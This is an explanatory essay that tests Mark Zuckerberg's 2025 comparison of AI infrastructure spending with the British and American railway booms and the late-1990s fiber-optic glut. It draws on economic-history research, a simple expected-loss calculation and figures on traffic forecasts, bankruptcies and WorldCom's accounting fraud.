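# Zuckerberg's comparison of AI spending with the railroad and fiber bubbles

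## What Zuckerberg said and the reasoning behind the bet

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that the surge in AI spending might well be a bubble. He compared it to the building of railroads and of the dot-com era's fiber-optic networks, saying that many of the builders went under but what they built proved valuable. Meta would keep building anyway, because he thought reaching superintelligence late would hurt the company more than "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human ability across most intellectual work.

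Zuckerberg was talking to the technology journalist Alex Heath on the first episode of the podcast Access, released on September 18 as *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). Heath published the passage on bubbles in his newsletter, Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*.

A bubble is a rise in asset prices and investment beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a sharp fall. A bubble can form even around a technology that changes the world, a lesson *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) draws from the telecom boom. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), the test is whether future cash flows can justify the prices investors pay. Overbuilding is narrower and means installing more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost, at least for some years.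 In AI the capacity is compute, mainly specialized chips in data centers that train and run the models. Spending on these long-lived assets, like spending on track or cable, is capital expenditure. It reduces reported profit gradually through depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life.

### The claims in the interview

When Heath raised the possibility of a bubble, Zuckerberg called it "quite possible" and gave a short theory of how infrastructure booms unfold. Some of its claims are easier to check than others.

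Zuckerberg began by arguing that the builders of railroads and fiber were pursuing something that proved "fundamentally very valuable", and in most cases more valuable than even the bubble's promoters had expected. The comparison with promoters' expectations is the bolder claim, because promoters usually expect a lot. It also leaves open who received the value. A railroad can greatly benefit the farmers and factories along the line while its shareholders lose everything, so the private return (what investors earn) and the social return (what the whole economy gains) need to be assessed separately.

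In Zuckerberg's account, builders take on too much debt and then "hit some blip", which may be a shock to the wider economy or just a couple of years in which demand fails to appear. Many of the companies go out of business, their assets become distressed, and whoever still has money has a "great opportunity to go buy more". In this account, the builders were right about the technology but wrong about financing and timing. He made the strong claim that the part about debt applied to "at least all of these past cases". He placed fiber in the dot-com bubble but said only "railroads", without naming a country or decade, so a fair test has to look at more than one railway boom.

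He ended by saying there were "compelling arguments" that AI could be an outlier. If models kept gaining capability and demand kept growing, he said, "maybe there is no collapse". Demand is the condition that bears on the mechanism he described, because a better model doesn't help a company repay its loans until somebody pays to use it. He did not commit to the exception, and said that, based on past build-outs, a collapse was "definitely a possibility".

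### The same view in 2024 and 2025

Zuckerberg had already made this argument in July 2024, when Emily Chang asked him in Bloomberg Originals' *Meet The New Mark Zuckerberg* whether AI was a bubble and when the money would come back. He said the fiber laid in the dot-com years became very valuable, but later than people had expected. He saw "a meaningful chance that a lot of the companies are overbuilding now", but thought every company investing was making a rational decision, because falling behind would leave it out of position on the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

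A week later he gave investors a more practical reason. *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that Llama 4, Meta's next model, would need almost ten times the compute of Llama 3. Data centers take a long time to build, so he said he would "rather risk building capacity before it is needed". At the time, Meta expected capital expenditure of $37 billion to $40 billion for the year.

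By May 2025 the figure he had in mind was $65 billion to $70 billion. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, recorded at its Sessions conference, he said that a bubble would be expensive but "not necessarily the end of the world". As evidence on timing, he said that the more ambitious forecasts of the previous few years had been the more accurate ones, and that Meta kept passing the goals it set. His example was the number of people using Meta AI. Meta places that assistant inside apps with billions of users, so the number is good evidence of how fast Meta can distribute a product but weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

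Between the 2024 interview and September 2025, Zuckerberg's estimate of the possible waste grew from "some number of billions of dollars" to a couple of hundred billion. He also narrowed his claim that the spending was rational. Molla, in *Zuckerberg: AI might be a bubble*, quotes him as saying that the risk lies in not being aggressive enough "at least for a company like Meta".

Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation of the bet on October 29, 2025, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He told analysts that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought it would take five, seven or more. Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare compute to improve recommendations and advertising in its core business. It might also sell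 some of it, since outside companies were asking for compute or for access to its models almost every week. In the worst case, he said, Meta would have "prebuilt for a couple of years". It would then take some loss and depreciation, slow down new construction and grow into the capacity it had already built.

### The $600 billion pledge

At a White House dinner on September 4, two weeks before the podcast, Zuckerberg told President Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A live microphone then caught him telling Trump he had not been sure "what number you wanted to go with" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

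The sum covers more than data centers, although some press reports treated it as a data center budget. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said at a Goldman Sachs conference later that month that it was "the total envelope" of the company's US investment plans from 2025 through 2028, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. MBI Deep Dives' *Notes and thoughts on Meta and Microsoft discussion at GS Communicopia* reports that she included all US operating spending as well as capital expenditure, and new hires also count. In November Meta (2025) described the commitment as "over $600 billion" for AI technology, infrastructure and workforce expansion.

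The $600 billion pledge averages $150 billion a year over four years. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives worldwide costs and expenses of $117.69 billion for 2025, and capital expenditure that year was $72.2 billion. The two figures cannot simply be added, because the expenses include depreciation on earlier purchases. Meta would therefore probably have spent much of the $600 billion in the United States anyway, so the pledge is a poor measure of the size of the AI bet.

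### The decision argument

Zuckerberg justified the bet by comparing two mistakes. If a company builds on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away and it turns out to be possible in three, the company is, in his phrase, "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. If the company builds for three years and has to wait five, it owns expensive equipment that is partly idle. He put the price of the idle equipment at a couple of hundred billion dollars and judged being late to be the greater loss, but gave no figure for that loss and no odds.

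A little algebra shows what the odds would have to be. Let C be the loss from building too early, L the loss from being late, and p the chance that superintelligence comes early. A company that builds early loses C if the early date proves wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. A company that builds slowly loses L if the early date proves right, an expected loss of pL. Building early pays if

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

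If C is $200 billion and L is $1 trillion, building makes sense when the probability of early arrival is above 200/1,200, or about 17%. Someone who gives early arrival a one-in-five chance should therefore still build. If lateness costs only $200 billion, the same as waste, the threshold rises to 50% and that person should wait. Zuckerberg's conclusion can be right even if he is probably wrong about the date, as long as L is several times C.

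A loss of $200 billion would equal about 2.8 years of Meta's capital expenditure at the 2025 rate, or 2.4 years of its operating income, which was $83.28 billion in 2025. Meta could survive that loss. If the loss would bankrupt Meta, comparing expected losses would be the wrong method, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from a bet that was favorable on average.

| C, loss from building too early | L, loss from being late | Building early pays if p is above |
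|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | 17% |
| $200 billion | $500 billion | 29% |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | 50% |
| $80 billion | $1 trillion | 7% |
| $80 billion | $200 billion | 29% |

The rows with C at $80 billion take Zuckerberg's worst case literally. If Meta bought $200 billion of equipment with a useful life of five years and left all of it idle for two, the straight-line depreciation over those two years would be $80 billion. (The five years are an assumption for the sake of the sum. Buildings last longer, and chips may become obsolete sooner.)

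### How far the premises hold

The case for the bet depends mostly on how much Meta would lose by being late, and that figure is Zuckerberg's own estimate. His experience with phones partly explains it. Meta reached phones through platforms that Apple and Google controlled, and he told Chang that it was "somewhat soul crushing" to build something and hear from Apple that he could not ship it. He wanted more control over the next platform. Yet Meta made its 2025 profits on those same phones. It also recovered after being late to short video. At Stripe's conference, Zuckerberg conceded that TikTok had grown large before Meta responded, and said that Meta was "pretty good" at clawing its way back. By October 2025, Reels, Meta's answer to TikTok, had an annual revenue run rate above $50 billion. Being late has hurt Meta before, but no one can point to a loss close to a trillion dollars.

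Superintelligence may be different if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because an early lead could then widen. Zuckerberg told Heath he had seen "glimpses" of this. He said an agent built on Llama 4 had made changes to Facebook's algorithm that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion, though such changes were still a low percentage of all improvements. This makes a large L conceivable but is not enough to estimate its value.

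The algebra also assumes that building early will put a company in position, which compute does not guarantee. After years of heavy spending, Zuckerberg started a new research lab in 2025 because, he told Heath, Meta was not on track to be at the frontier. The capacity does help with recruitment. He wanted Meta to have far more compute per researcher than any other lab, and The Information noted that he linked the data centers to hiring. But if the capacity has only an even chance of putting Meta in position, building early saves half of L on average. A $1 trillion loss from being late then counts as $500 billion, and the threshold rises from 17% to at least 29%.

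Spare capacity has the opposite effect, since whatever it earns reduces C. Meta had some evidence that more compute would earn money. Zuckerberg described the apps and the advertising business as "compute-starved", and Li reported that a new ad-ranking model using more compute had raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2% in testing. A gain of that size is worth a lot to a company with $50 billion of advertising revenue a quarter. The tests do not show whether the next $100 billion of compute would earn as well as the last few billion. Li also mentioned a middle course between building and waiting, in which Meta prepares data center sites in advance so that it can add capacity quickly when the need is clear.

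Selling surplus compute is a less reliable fallback because Meta's rivals reason the same way. In the week of the Bloomberg interview, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". According to a CNBC story on NBC DFW's site, David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia called the pattern a "cycle of competitive escalation" and took Zuckerberg's and Pichai's remarks as confirmation that game theory and fear of missing out were driving the spending. If superintelligence came late, the other large builders would have spare compute to sell at the same time as Meta, and C would climb back toward the full $200 billion. Part of L is business that one company takes from another, and if they all build early, none of them gains the lead it was spending to get.

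*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to human-level AI as a problem of when to invest, with a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner and a risk of catastrophe that grows with the speed of deployment. For some parameter values, competition pushes firms to invest as fast as they can even though the expected value is negative. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not measure Meta's actual situation, but it shows that every company can be making a rational decision even though the companies will jointly lose money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds a caution about p: firms may spend because they fear a rival's success, without having concluded that advanced AI is near. If so, the size of the build-out is poor evidence that advanced AI will arrive early.

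### Who bears the loss

Zuckerberg controls Meta, although other people own most of it. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one, according to the investor coalition ICCR. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 342.4 million Class B and 2,196.0 million Class A shares in April 2026, so Class B accounts for about 61% of the votes but only 13.5% of the stock. According to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Class B. If Meta lost $200 billion, roughly $26 billion of the loss would fall on him and the rest on shareholders who cannot outvote him.

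Zuckerberg's voting control does not by itself make the bet reckless. Each of his shares would lose as much as anyone else's, and few people have so much of their wealth in one company. Meta's board defends the structure by saying it lets management focus on the long term. But a founder may value control of the next platform for reasons that don't benefit shareholders financially, and if his estimate of L is too high, nobody else at Meta has the votes to overrule him.

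Zuckerberg compared Meta favorably with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Heath it was an "open question" how far they could keep raising money, since that depended partly on economic conditions outside their control (quoted in Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). Meta could pay for most of its build-out from advertising, and at the end of September 2025 it held $44.4 billion in cash and marketable securities against $28.8 billion of debt. By his theory that debt and a blip bring the builders down, Meta was starting from a safer position. But on the October call, Li said that Meta was also drawing on "additional pools of cost efficient capital". The more Meta relies on outside financing for the build-out, the more his worry about OpenAI and Anthropic applies to it too.

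## The railway booms in Britain and the United States

British and American railway builders raised money differently, which matters for Zuckerberg's claim that too much debt brought them down. In Britain in the 1840s, nearly all the money came from individuals who bought shares. In the United States after the Civil War, builders sold bonds and received government land and loans.

### The British Railway Mania

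Every British line needed its own act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. According to Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, promoters first advertised for subscribers and collected a deposit of 10% on each share. By the end of November they filed their application, with a contract in which the subscribers committed to provide three-quarters of the capital. A committee of five members of Parliament, who had to declare that they had no interest in the line, then considered the application. Promoters made 63 applications in 1843, 199 in 1844 and 562 in 1845. Railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, according to Quinn and Turner (2020) in *Democratising Speculation*, a chapter of their book *Boom and Bust*.

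The deposit bought a part-paid share. Suppose a share costs £20 and the holder has paid £2 of it. The company can call for the other £18 in instalments as construction goes on. If the price of a full share rises to £21, the part-paid share rises from £2 to £3. That £1 is 5% of the full price but 50% of the cash the holder put in. If the full share instead falls to £18, the holder's stake is wiped out and the holder still owes £18. Investors could therefore take on large positions without borrowing, and they could sell them quickly because the certificates for new lines passed freely from hand to hand. Part-paid shares thus helped provide all three conditions that Quinn and Turner say in *Boom and Bust* a bubble needs: assets that are easy to trade, plentiful money or credit, and speculators.

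The table draws on figures for the boom that Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, compiled in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Miles authorized | Miles in service | Railway investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
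| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |

At the peak in 1847, railways took half of all investment in Britain. Parliament authorized 9,768 miles between 1844 and 1848, and by 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, a little over half that length. Spending stayed high long after the excitement had gone because companies had already spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return looked better than abandoning them for none.

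Share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. The decline was slow partly because dividends held up for longer. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, followed the railways that were already running when the boom began. Their dividends rose from 4.4% of the money shareholders had paid in at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then dropped to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Someone who bought these shares at the start of 1843 and held them for eight years made about 7% in total, including dividends, while other shares returned 57%. Someone who bought at the peak in August 1845 lost 44%.

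Most of the damage came from the newer lines. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares were issued at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the time she wrote about them in 1849. That year, a committee of inquiry found that the parts of the company's network authorized before the Mania were earning 7.0%, while those authorized in 1845 were earning 0.6% and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1%.

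### Whether investors should have known better

Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough published information to see that their hopes could not be fulfilled. Promoters estimated revenue with the help of "traffic takers", who counted the coach passengers on a route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. This method had worked well in the 1830s. On six large lines, revenue in 1843 came to 80% of the estimate made in 1836, and profit to 89%. Construction cost twice as much as planned, so the return was 4.5% instead of 10.3%. In the 1840s the traffic takers applied the same method to many competing lines at once and counted the same travelers several times over.

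His proof uses only arithmetic, starting from the roughly 358 million miles that passengers traveled by coach in Britain in 1834. Twice that mileage, at two old pence a mile, would bring in about £6 million a year. Freight would add a little over £3 million if it kept its 1845 proportion to passenger revenue, for a total of roughly £9 million. The traffic takers' separate forecasts added up to at least £24 million. Investors hoped for a 10% return, which required revenue of £30 million to £60 million by about 1850. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published a similar warning in October 1846, on the twentieth page of a very long article, but investors ignored it.

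Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million. Odlyzko's calculation would have been more than a third too low because the traffic takers' method did not account for economic growth, but an investor who made this calculation in 1846 would still have sold.

Campbell and Turner doubt the traditional account of a gullible public. In the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, they found that clergymen and women, who are often mocked in accounts of the Mania, had pledged 1.2% of the capital. Merchants had pledged 30.7%, and the top 4% of subscribers provided half of the total. The lists are good evidence of who launched the new companies but weaker evidence of who owned them when prices fell, because subscribers could sell to others and the 1846 list left out anyone who had pledged less than £2,000.

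Campbell also tested whether prices were unreasonable by comparing the dividend yields of railway shares with those of other companies in each of 417 weeks. Based on current dividends alone, the railways looked overpriced in 80 weeks. The number fell to zero when he allowed for dividend growth over the next two years, but rose to 41 when he allowed for six years of growth. He concludes that investors priced the near future sensibly but could not foresee what came after. Another explanation is that shares fall when a new technology becomes so widespread that its risks become risks to the whole economy. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence of this in the 1840s.

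Campbell's and Odlyzko's results are partly compatible. A railway took several years to build and decades to repay its cost, so investors could be right about the next two dividends and still make a ruinous mistake. Campbell and Odlyzko disagree about whether investors could have looked further ahead. Campbell says that the potato blight of 1845, the financial crisis of 1847 and the scale of the new building were hard to foresee. Odlyzko seems to have the better argument about the scale of building, since investors could have added up the mileage Parliament had authorized. But he concedes that the case is less conclusive for the middle of 1845, when prices peaked and the largest batch of lines had not yet reached Parliament.

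### American bonds and two panics

British railways usually joined towns that coaches and canals already served, whereas the customers for a railroad across the northern plains had yet to move there. American builders nevertheless paid for such lines largely with bonds, which required interest payments whether or not the settlers had arrived. The federal government added land grants and cheap loans. According to an Independent Institute review of Richard White's *Railroaded*, the official reasoning was that western lines would otherwise be built too slowly or not at all.

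Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker who had sold the Union's Civil War bonds to the public, tried to sell bonds the same way for the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The bonds sold slowly, and Cooke's bank lent the railroad money that the bank could not recover. The bank closed on September 18, 1873. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days, and a long depression followed. The Northern Pacific stopped building at the Missouri River, went bankrupt in 1875, and did not complete its line until 1883.

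The Northern Pacific failed again in 1893. The Philadelphia and Reading had gone into receivership that February, just before the year's panic, and the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe also did so by the end of the year. By the middle of 1894, receivers were running about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage. In a receivership, a court appoints someone to operate the railroad while its creditors and owners settle who gets what. The trains kept running, and holders of the old bonds and shares took the losses.

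White, a historian at Stanford, argues in *Railroaded* that the United States should not have built the transcontinental lines when it did. He disputes whether it should have built them in the nineteenth century at all, as Reviews in History notes. In his account, the West had too few people to support the lines, and their managers were often incompetent. Promoters still grew rich, partly by hiring construction companies they owned, while the public bore much of the cost in land and loans and also suffered from political corruption. White told an audience that it would have been better "if we had waited 30 or 40 years", according to *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012).

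One reply is that the West had few people because it had no railroads. The Donner Summit Historical Society calls White's point about timing a "chicken and the egg" argument, and notes that the railroad opened California to settlers and gave its farmers a national market. The historian Donald Worster, quoted in The Week, admired the book as business history but thought its complaint too small, since it amounted to saying that the lines were built in the wrong places and the wrong decade. The settlement argument is a fair defense of building ahead of demand, though it works better for the first line across the West than for the fourth or fifth. It also does not explain why the Northern Pacific still could not pay its interest in 1893, even with a finished line and ten more years of settlement.

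### What the railroads were worth

Economists have estimated the benefit by asking what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads. Robert Fogel set out the best-known method in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and developed it in a book two years later. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the railroads' freight by river, canal and wagon, and called this extra cost the "social saving". If a load costs $10 to ship by rail and would have cost $15 by boat and wagon, the saving is $5. Fogel regarded this as an upper limit, because without railroads people would have moved production around and shipped less by the expensive routes. He put the saving at no more than 5% of national product, which the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* calls "decidedly underwhelming". Many of his readers had thought railroads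 indispensable to American growth.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated the railroads' value from land values instead of freight bills. They built a database of railroads and waterways to find the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They then calculated each county's "market access", which is greater when a county can trade cheaply with many large markets. A new line in Ohio can raise market access in Iowa, so the measure includes effects far from the track. As the network grew between 1870 and 1890, a 1% rise in market access went with a rise of about 1.1% in the value of farmland. They used that relationship to estimate that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 64%. Extra canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%. The published version (Donaldson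 and Hornbeck 2016) put the fall at 60%.

Fogel's 5% loss is a share of one year's income for the whole economy, while Donaldson and Hornbeck's 60% loss is a share of the price of farmland, which reflects many years of future income. Converted into a yearly loss, Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate is a little over 3% of national product for agriculture alone, which is somewhat more than Fogel's figure for agricultural freight but of the same order of magnitude. They disagree with Fogel more sharply about substitutes, because he thought new canals could have replaced much of what the railroads did.

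Fogel's upper limit also assumes that an extra dollar of goods costs about a dollar to make, so that cheaper freight brings no gain beyond the savings on freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, find that this was not true of factories, which could have gained by using more labor, material and capital. When railroads widened their markets, the factories expanded and their revenue grew by more than their costs. Counties where market access rose by one standard deviation more than elsewhere between 1860 and 1880 gained about 20% in productivity. If these findings are right, Fogel's upper limit was too low.

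These estimates don't refute White, because they compare the whole American network with no network, while he objects to particular lines built at a particular time. A network can be worth a great deal even if its last few thousand miles are worth less than they cost, as the York and North Midland's accounts showed on a smaller scale. The estimates also leave out losses that never appeared in land prices or factory accounts, above all those of the Native Americans whose land the western lines opened to settlers.

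### How well Zuckerberg's account fits

Zuckerberg was right that railways proved very valuable. His bolder claim, that they usually proved more valuable than even the promoters expected, is true of Britain only in the long run. Investors in the 1840s were counting on up to £60 million of railway revenue a year by about 1850, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. By 1905 it had reached £109.4 million, or 6% of GDP. Discounted at 5% a year, which Victorians considered a good normal return on shares, that £109.4 million was worth only about £7.5 million in 1850, so the later growth came too late to prove the 1840s investors right financially. The claim is harder to check for America, because Fogel's and Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimates measure railroads' effect on the economy but don't compare it with what promoters had promised.

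Zuckerberg's claim about debt fits the United States well but not Britain in the 1840s, where investors thought a railway should raise its capital from shares and borrow only in an emergency. Companies did borrow and issue preference shares as money got tight, but shareholders had the heavier obligation because they owed the unpaid part of their shares. When companies demanded that money, households ran short of cash. *Railway Mania*, a research site on the episode, says that many investors struggled to pay and that companies abandoned many schemes. The "blip" in Zuckerberg's theory can therefore cause harm without much corporate debt, as long as somebody has promised money they do not have.

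Odlyzko describes only a few British lines as effectively bankrupt at the end of the Mania. Companies disappeared mostly by merging, and mergers reduced the 64 railways listed in the *Railway Times* at the start of 1843 to 25 by the end of 1850. British shareholders usually ended up owning part of a working railway that paid very little.

The Union Pacific is a good American example of Zuckerberg's "great opportunity to go buy more." E. H. Harriman took control of it as it came out of receivership in the late 1890s and made a fortune from it. Having money to buy other companies' assets is an advantage only if the buyer waits for prices to fall, and in Britain much of the buying came too early. Established railways, expecting high profits, bought or leased other lines during the boom. The sellers did very well at the expense of the buyers' shareholders.

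Railways had high social value in both countries but did not earn investors good returns, and bad timing was only part of the reason. In America the network raised the price of farmland, but a railroad could collect a share of that increase only through its freight rates or by owning land, which is one argument for the land grants. In Britain competition passed much of the benefit to passengers. Promoters had expected the York and North Midland's branch to Harrogate, a spa town, to earn £20,000 a year. The branch cost four times the estimate, and it earned only £10,557 because by then passengers could choose from three lines to Harrogate. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honor to the country but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

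This does not make the Mania a good way to pay for a railway system. The economist Tim Harford put the popular version, that investors lost their money but the country got its railways, to Quinn, Turner and Odlyzko. He reports in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025) that they were "less sanguine". Building three lines to Harrogate, for example, used labor and iron that could have gone elsewhere. However, Odlyzko (2016) thinks that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because most experts of the time misunderstood what would drive demand.

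Zuckerberg also allowed that AI might boom without collapsing. Britain's smaller railway mania of the mid-1830s came close to doing so. Share prices fell when the first excitement passed, but the new lines did well enough that investors profited, as Odlyzko (2010) shows in *This time is different*. Many people trusted the forecasts of the 1840s because they had heard the same warnings ten years earlier, when the people who ignored them made money.

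## The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s

American carriers in the late 1990s, like British railway investors in the 1840s, trusted a traffic forecast that had been right a few years earlier. Internet traffic had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, and companies laid optical fiber as though it were still growing that fast. By 2002 most of the fiber carried no traffic, and many of its owners were bankrupt.

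### Why carriers laid so much

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let new companies compete in American telephone markets just as web browsers were turning the internet into a consumer service. Railroads and pipeline companies already owned routes where cable could be buried. Williams was a gas pipeline company, and Qwest began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, so some of the new cable ran beside old track. Global Crossing built the first transatlantic cable that did not belong to a consortium of established telephone companies.

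Fiber was cheap compared with the digging needed to lay it. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) put the cost of building the networks at $1 million a mile or more. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies worldwide had spent $35 billion in two years while laying 100 million miles of fiber, an average of $350 for each mile of a single strand. A carrier that had paid to open a street therefore had good reason to put in far more strands than it needed. Carriers often laid four pipes, called conduits, and pulled cable through only one. They were less willing to share a trench. Gerena describes companies in Washington, D.C., laying fiber next to fiber a rival had laid the month before, until the mayor imposed a moratorium.

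Investors supplied the money on easy terms, much of it as debt. Level 3, a new carrier that spent more than $10 billion on construction, planned to cut prices by about half each year. It expected customers to buy three times as much in response, which would raise revenue by about 50%, but the plan depended on demand growing that fast.

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003) that changes in technology and regulation had made any forecast highly uncertain. Greenstein and Mazzeo found in *Differentiation Strategy and Market Deregulation* (2003) that new local telephone companies still considered demand and their rivals' strategies when deciding which cities to enter.

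### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the claim's first appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which cited UUNet's chief scientist. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998.

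Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold in three years. A carrier that built for the faster rate and got the slower one would have almost 250 times the network it needed after three years.

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) found in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was in fact growing by about 100% a year. They worked at AT&T's research laboratories and published this result in October 1998, when much of the construction was still to come. The table compares the estimates for US backbones in *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with what the 100-day claim implies. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

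| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

Public information was enough to reject the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of about 150 million American users would have been using 5 megabits a second around the clock. Most of them had telephone modems that could carry barely 1% of that.

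Coffman and Odlyzko also checked the popular belief that customers would fill any capacity a carrier installed. In May 1998 JANET, the network that connects British universities, doubled its link to the United States and announced that usage of the new capacity was brisk. By its own statistics, however, traffic rose by less than a third, and weekday use fell from nearly 60% of the link's capacity to about 35%.

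UUNet's executives may not have meant to mislead anyone. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2010) explained that they were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network, which was gaining market share. At a 1998 conference, an engineer asked the UUNet executive John Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity without either man noticing the difference. But this doesn't explain everything the company said. Dreazen reports that as late as September 2000, UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

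### More capacity from the same glass

Carriers were also learning to send far more data down each strand. In wavelength-division multiplexing, several lasers shine different colors of light into one strand, and each color carries a separate stream of data. One device combines the colors at the start of the line and another separates them at the end. If each color carries 10 gigabits a second, going from one color to 80 raises the strand's capacity from 10 gigabits a second to 800 without laying more cable. Around 1995, the industry thought eight colors would be enough for the foreseeable future.

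Odlyzko estimated in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, long-distance fiber mileage grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand grew a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Fourfold may seem too low when internet traffic doubled four times, but the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks in 1997. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year. Private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Over four years, demand therefore grew by a factor of

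0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 0.66 + 1.73 + 1.60 ≈ 4.

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 2,500-fold in about three years, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a severe shortage. At the actual growth rate, carriers could in principle have met demand many times over by installing better equipment on the fiber they already had.

### Dark fiber and falling prices

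The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. By September 2002, the research firm TeleGeography put the share in use nationwide at 2.7%, according to Dreazen. The consulting firm TeleChoice estimated that a smaller share, 80%, was unlit, or dark, and forecast that carriers could use it up as early as 2004, Channel Futures (2001) reported. In *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, TeleChoice and its client Williams Communications said that only three US routes had a glut and objected to counting dark fiber at all. Williams went bankrupt in April 2002, but the objection has some merit. Spare strands cost little, so the dark share exaggerates how much money carriers wasted.

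Prices are better evidence of a glut. Mark (2002), in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, reported that the price of a New York to Los Angeles circuit had fallen from $1.8 million a year to less than $150,000 in two years. Prices between major cities in the United States and Europe had fallen by about 70% a year for three years. When the price falls by 70% and traffic doubles, revenue falls by 40% (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). Had traffic grown 12.5-fold instead, revenue would have nearly quadrupled.

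### The bankruptcies and the fraud

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Its forecast that demand would double each year was about right, but it wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors got all three and built for much higher demand than Global Crossing had forecast, and in 2001 the price of a New York to London contract fell sixfold, according to an Associated Press story in the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002).

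WorldCom followed in July with a bankruptcy filing that listed more than $107 billion in assets. PBS NewsHour's *WorldCom Files for Largest Bankruptcy in U.S. History* (2002) described it as the country's biggest bankruptcy. WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written for the company's board, found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

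Most of WorldCom's fraud concerned line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data. In 1999 and 2000 its finance staff made these costs look smaller by improperly drawing down money set aside for future bills. When those reserves ran low, the staff recorded line costs as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. That moved the expense out of the current year and spread it over many later ones. The aim was to report line costs of about 42% of revenue when the real figure was typically above 50%.

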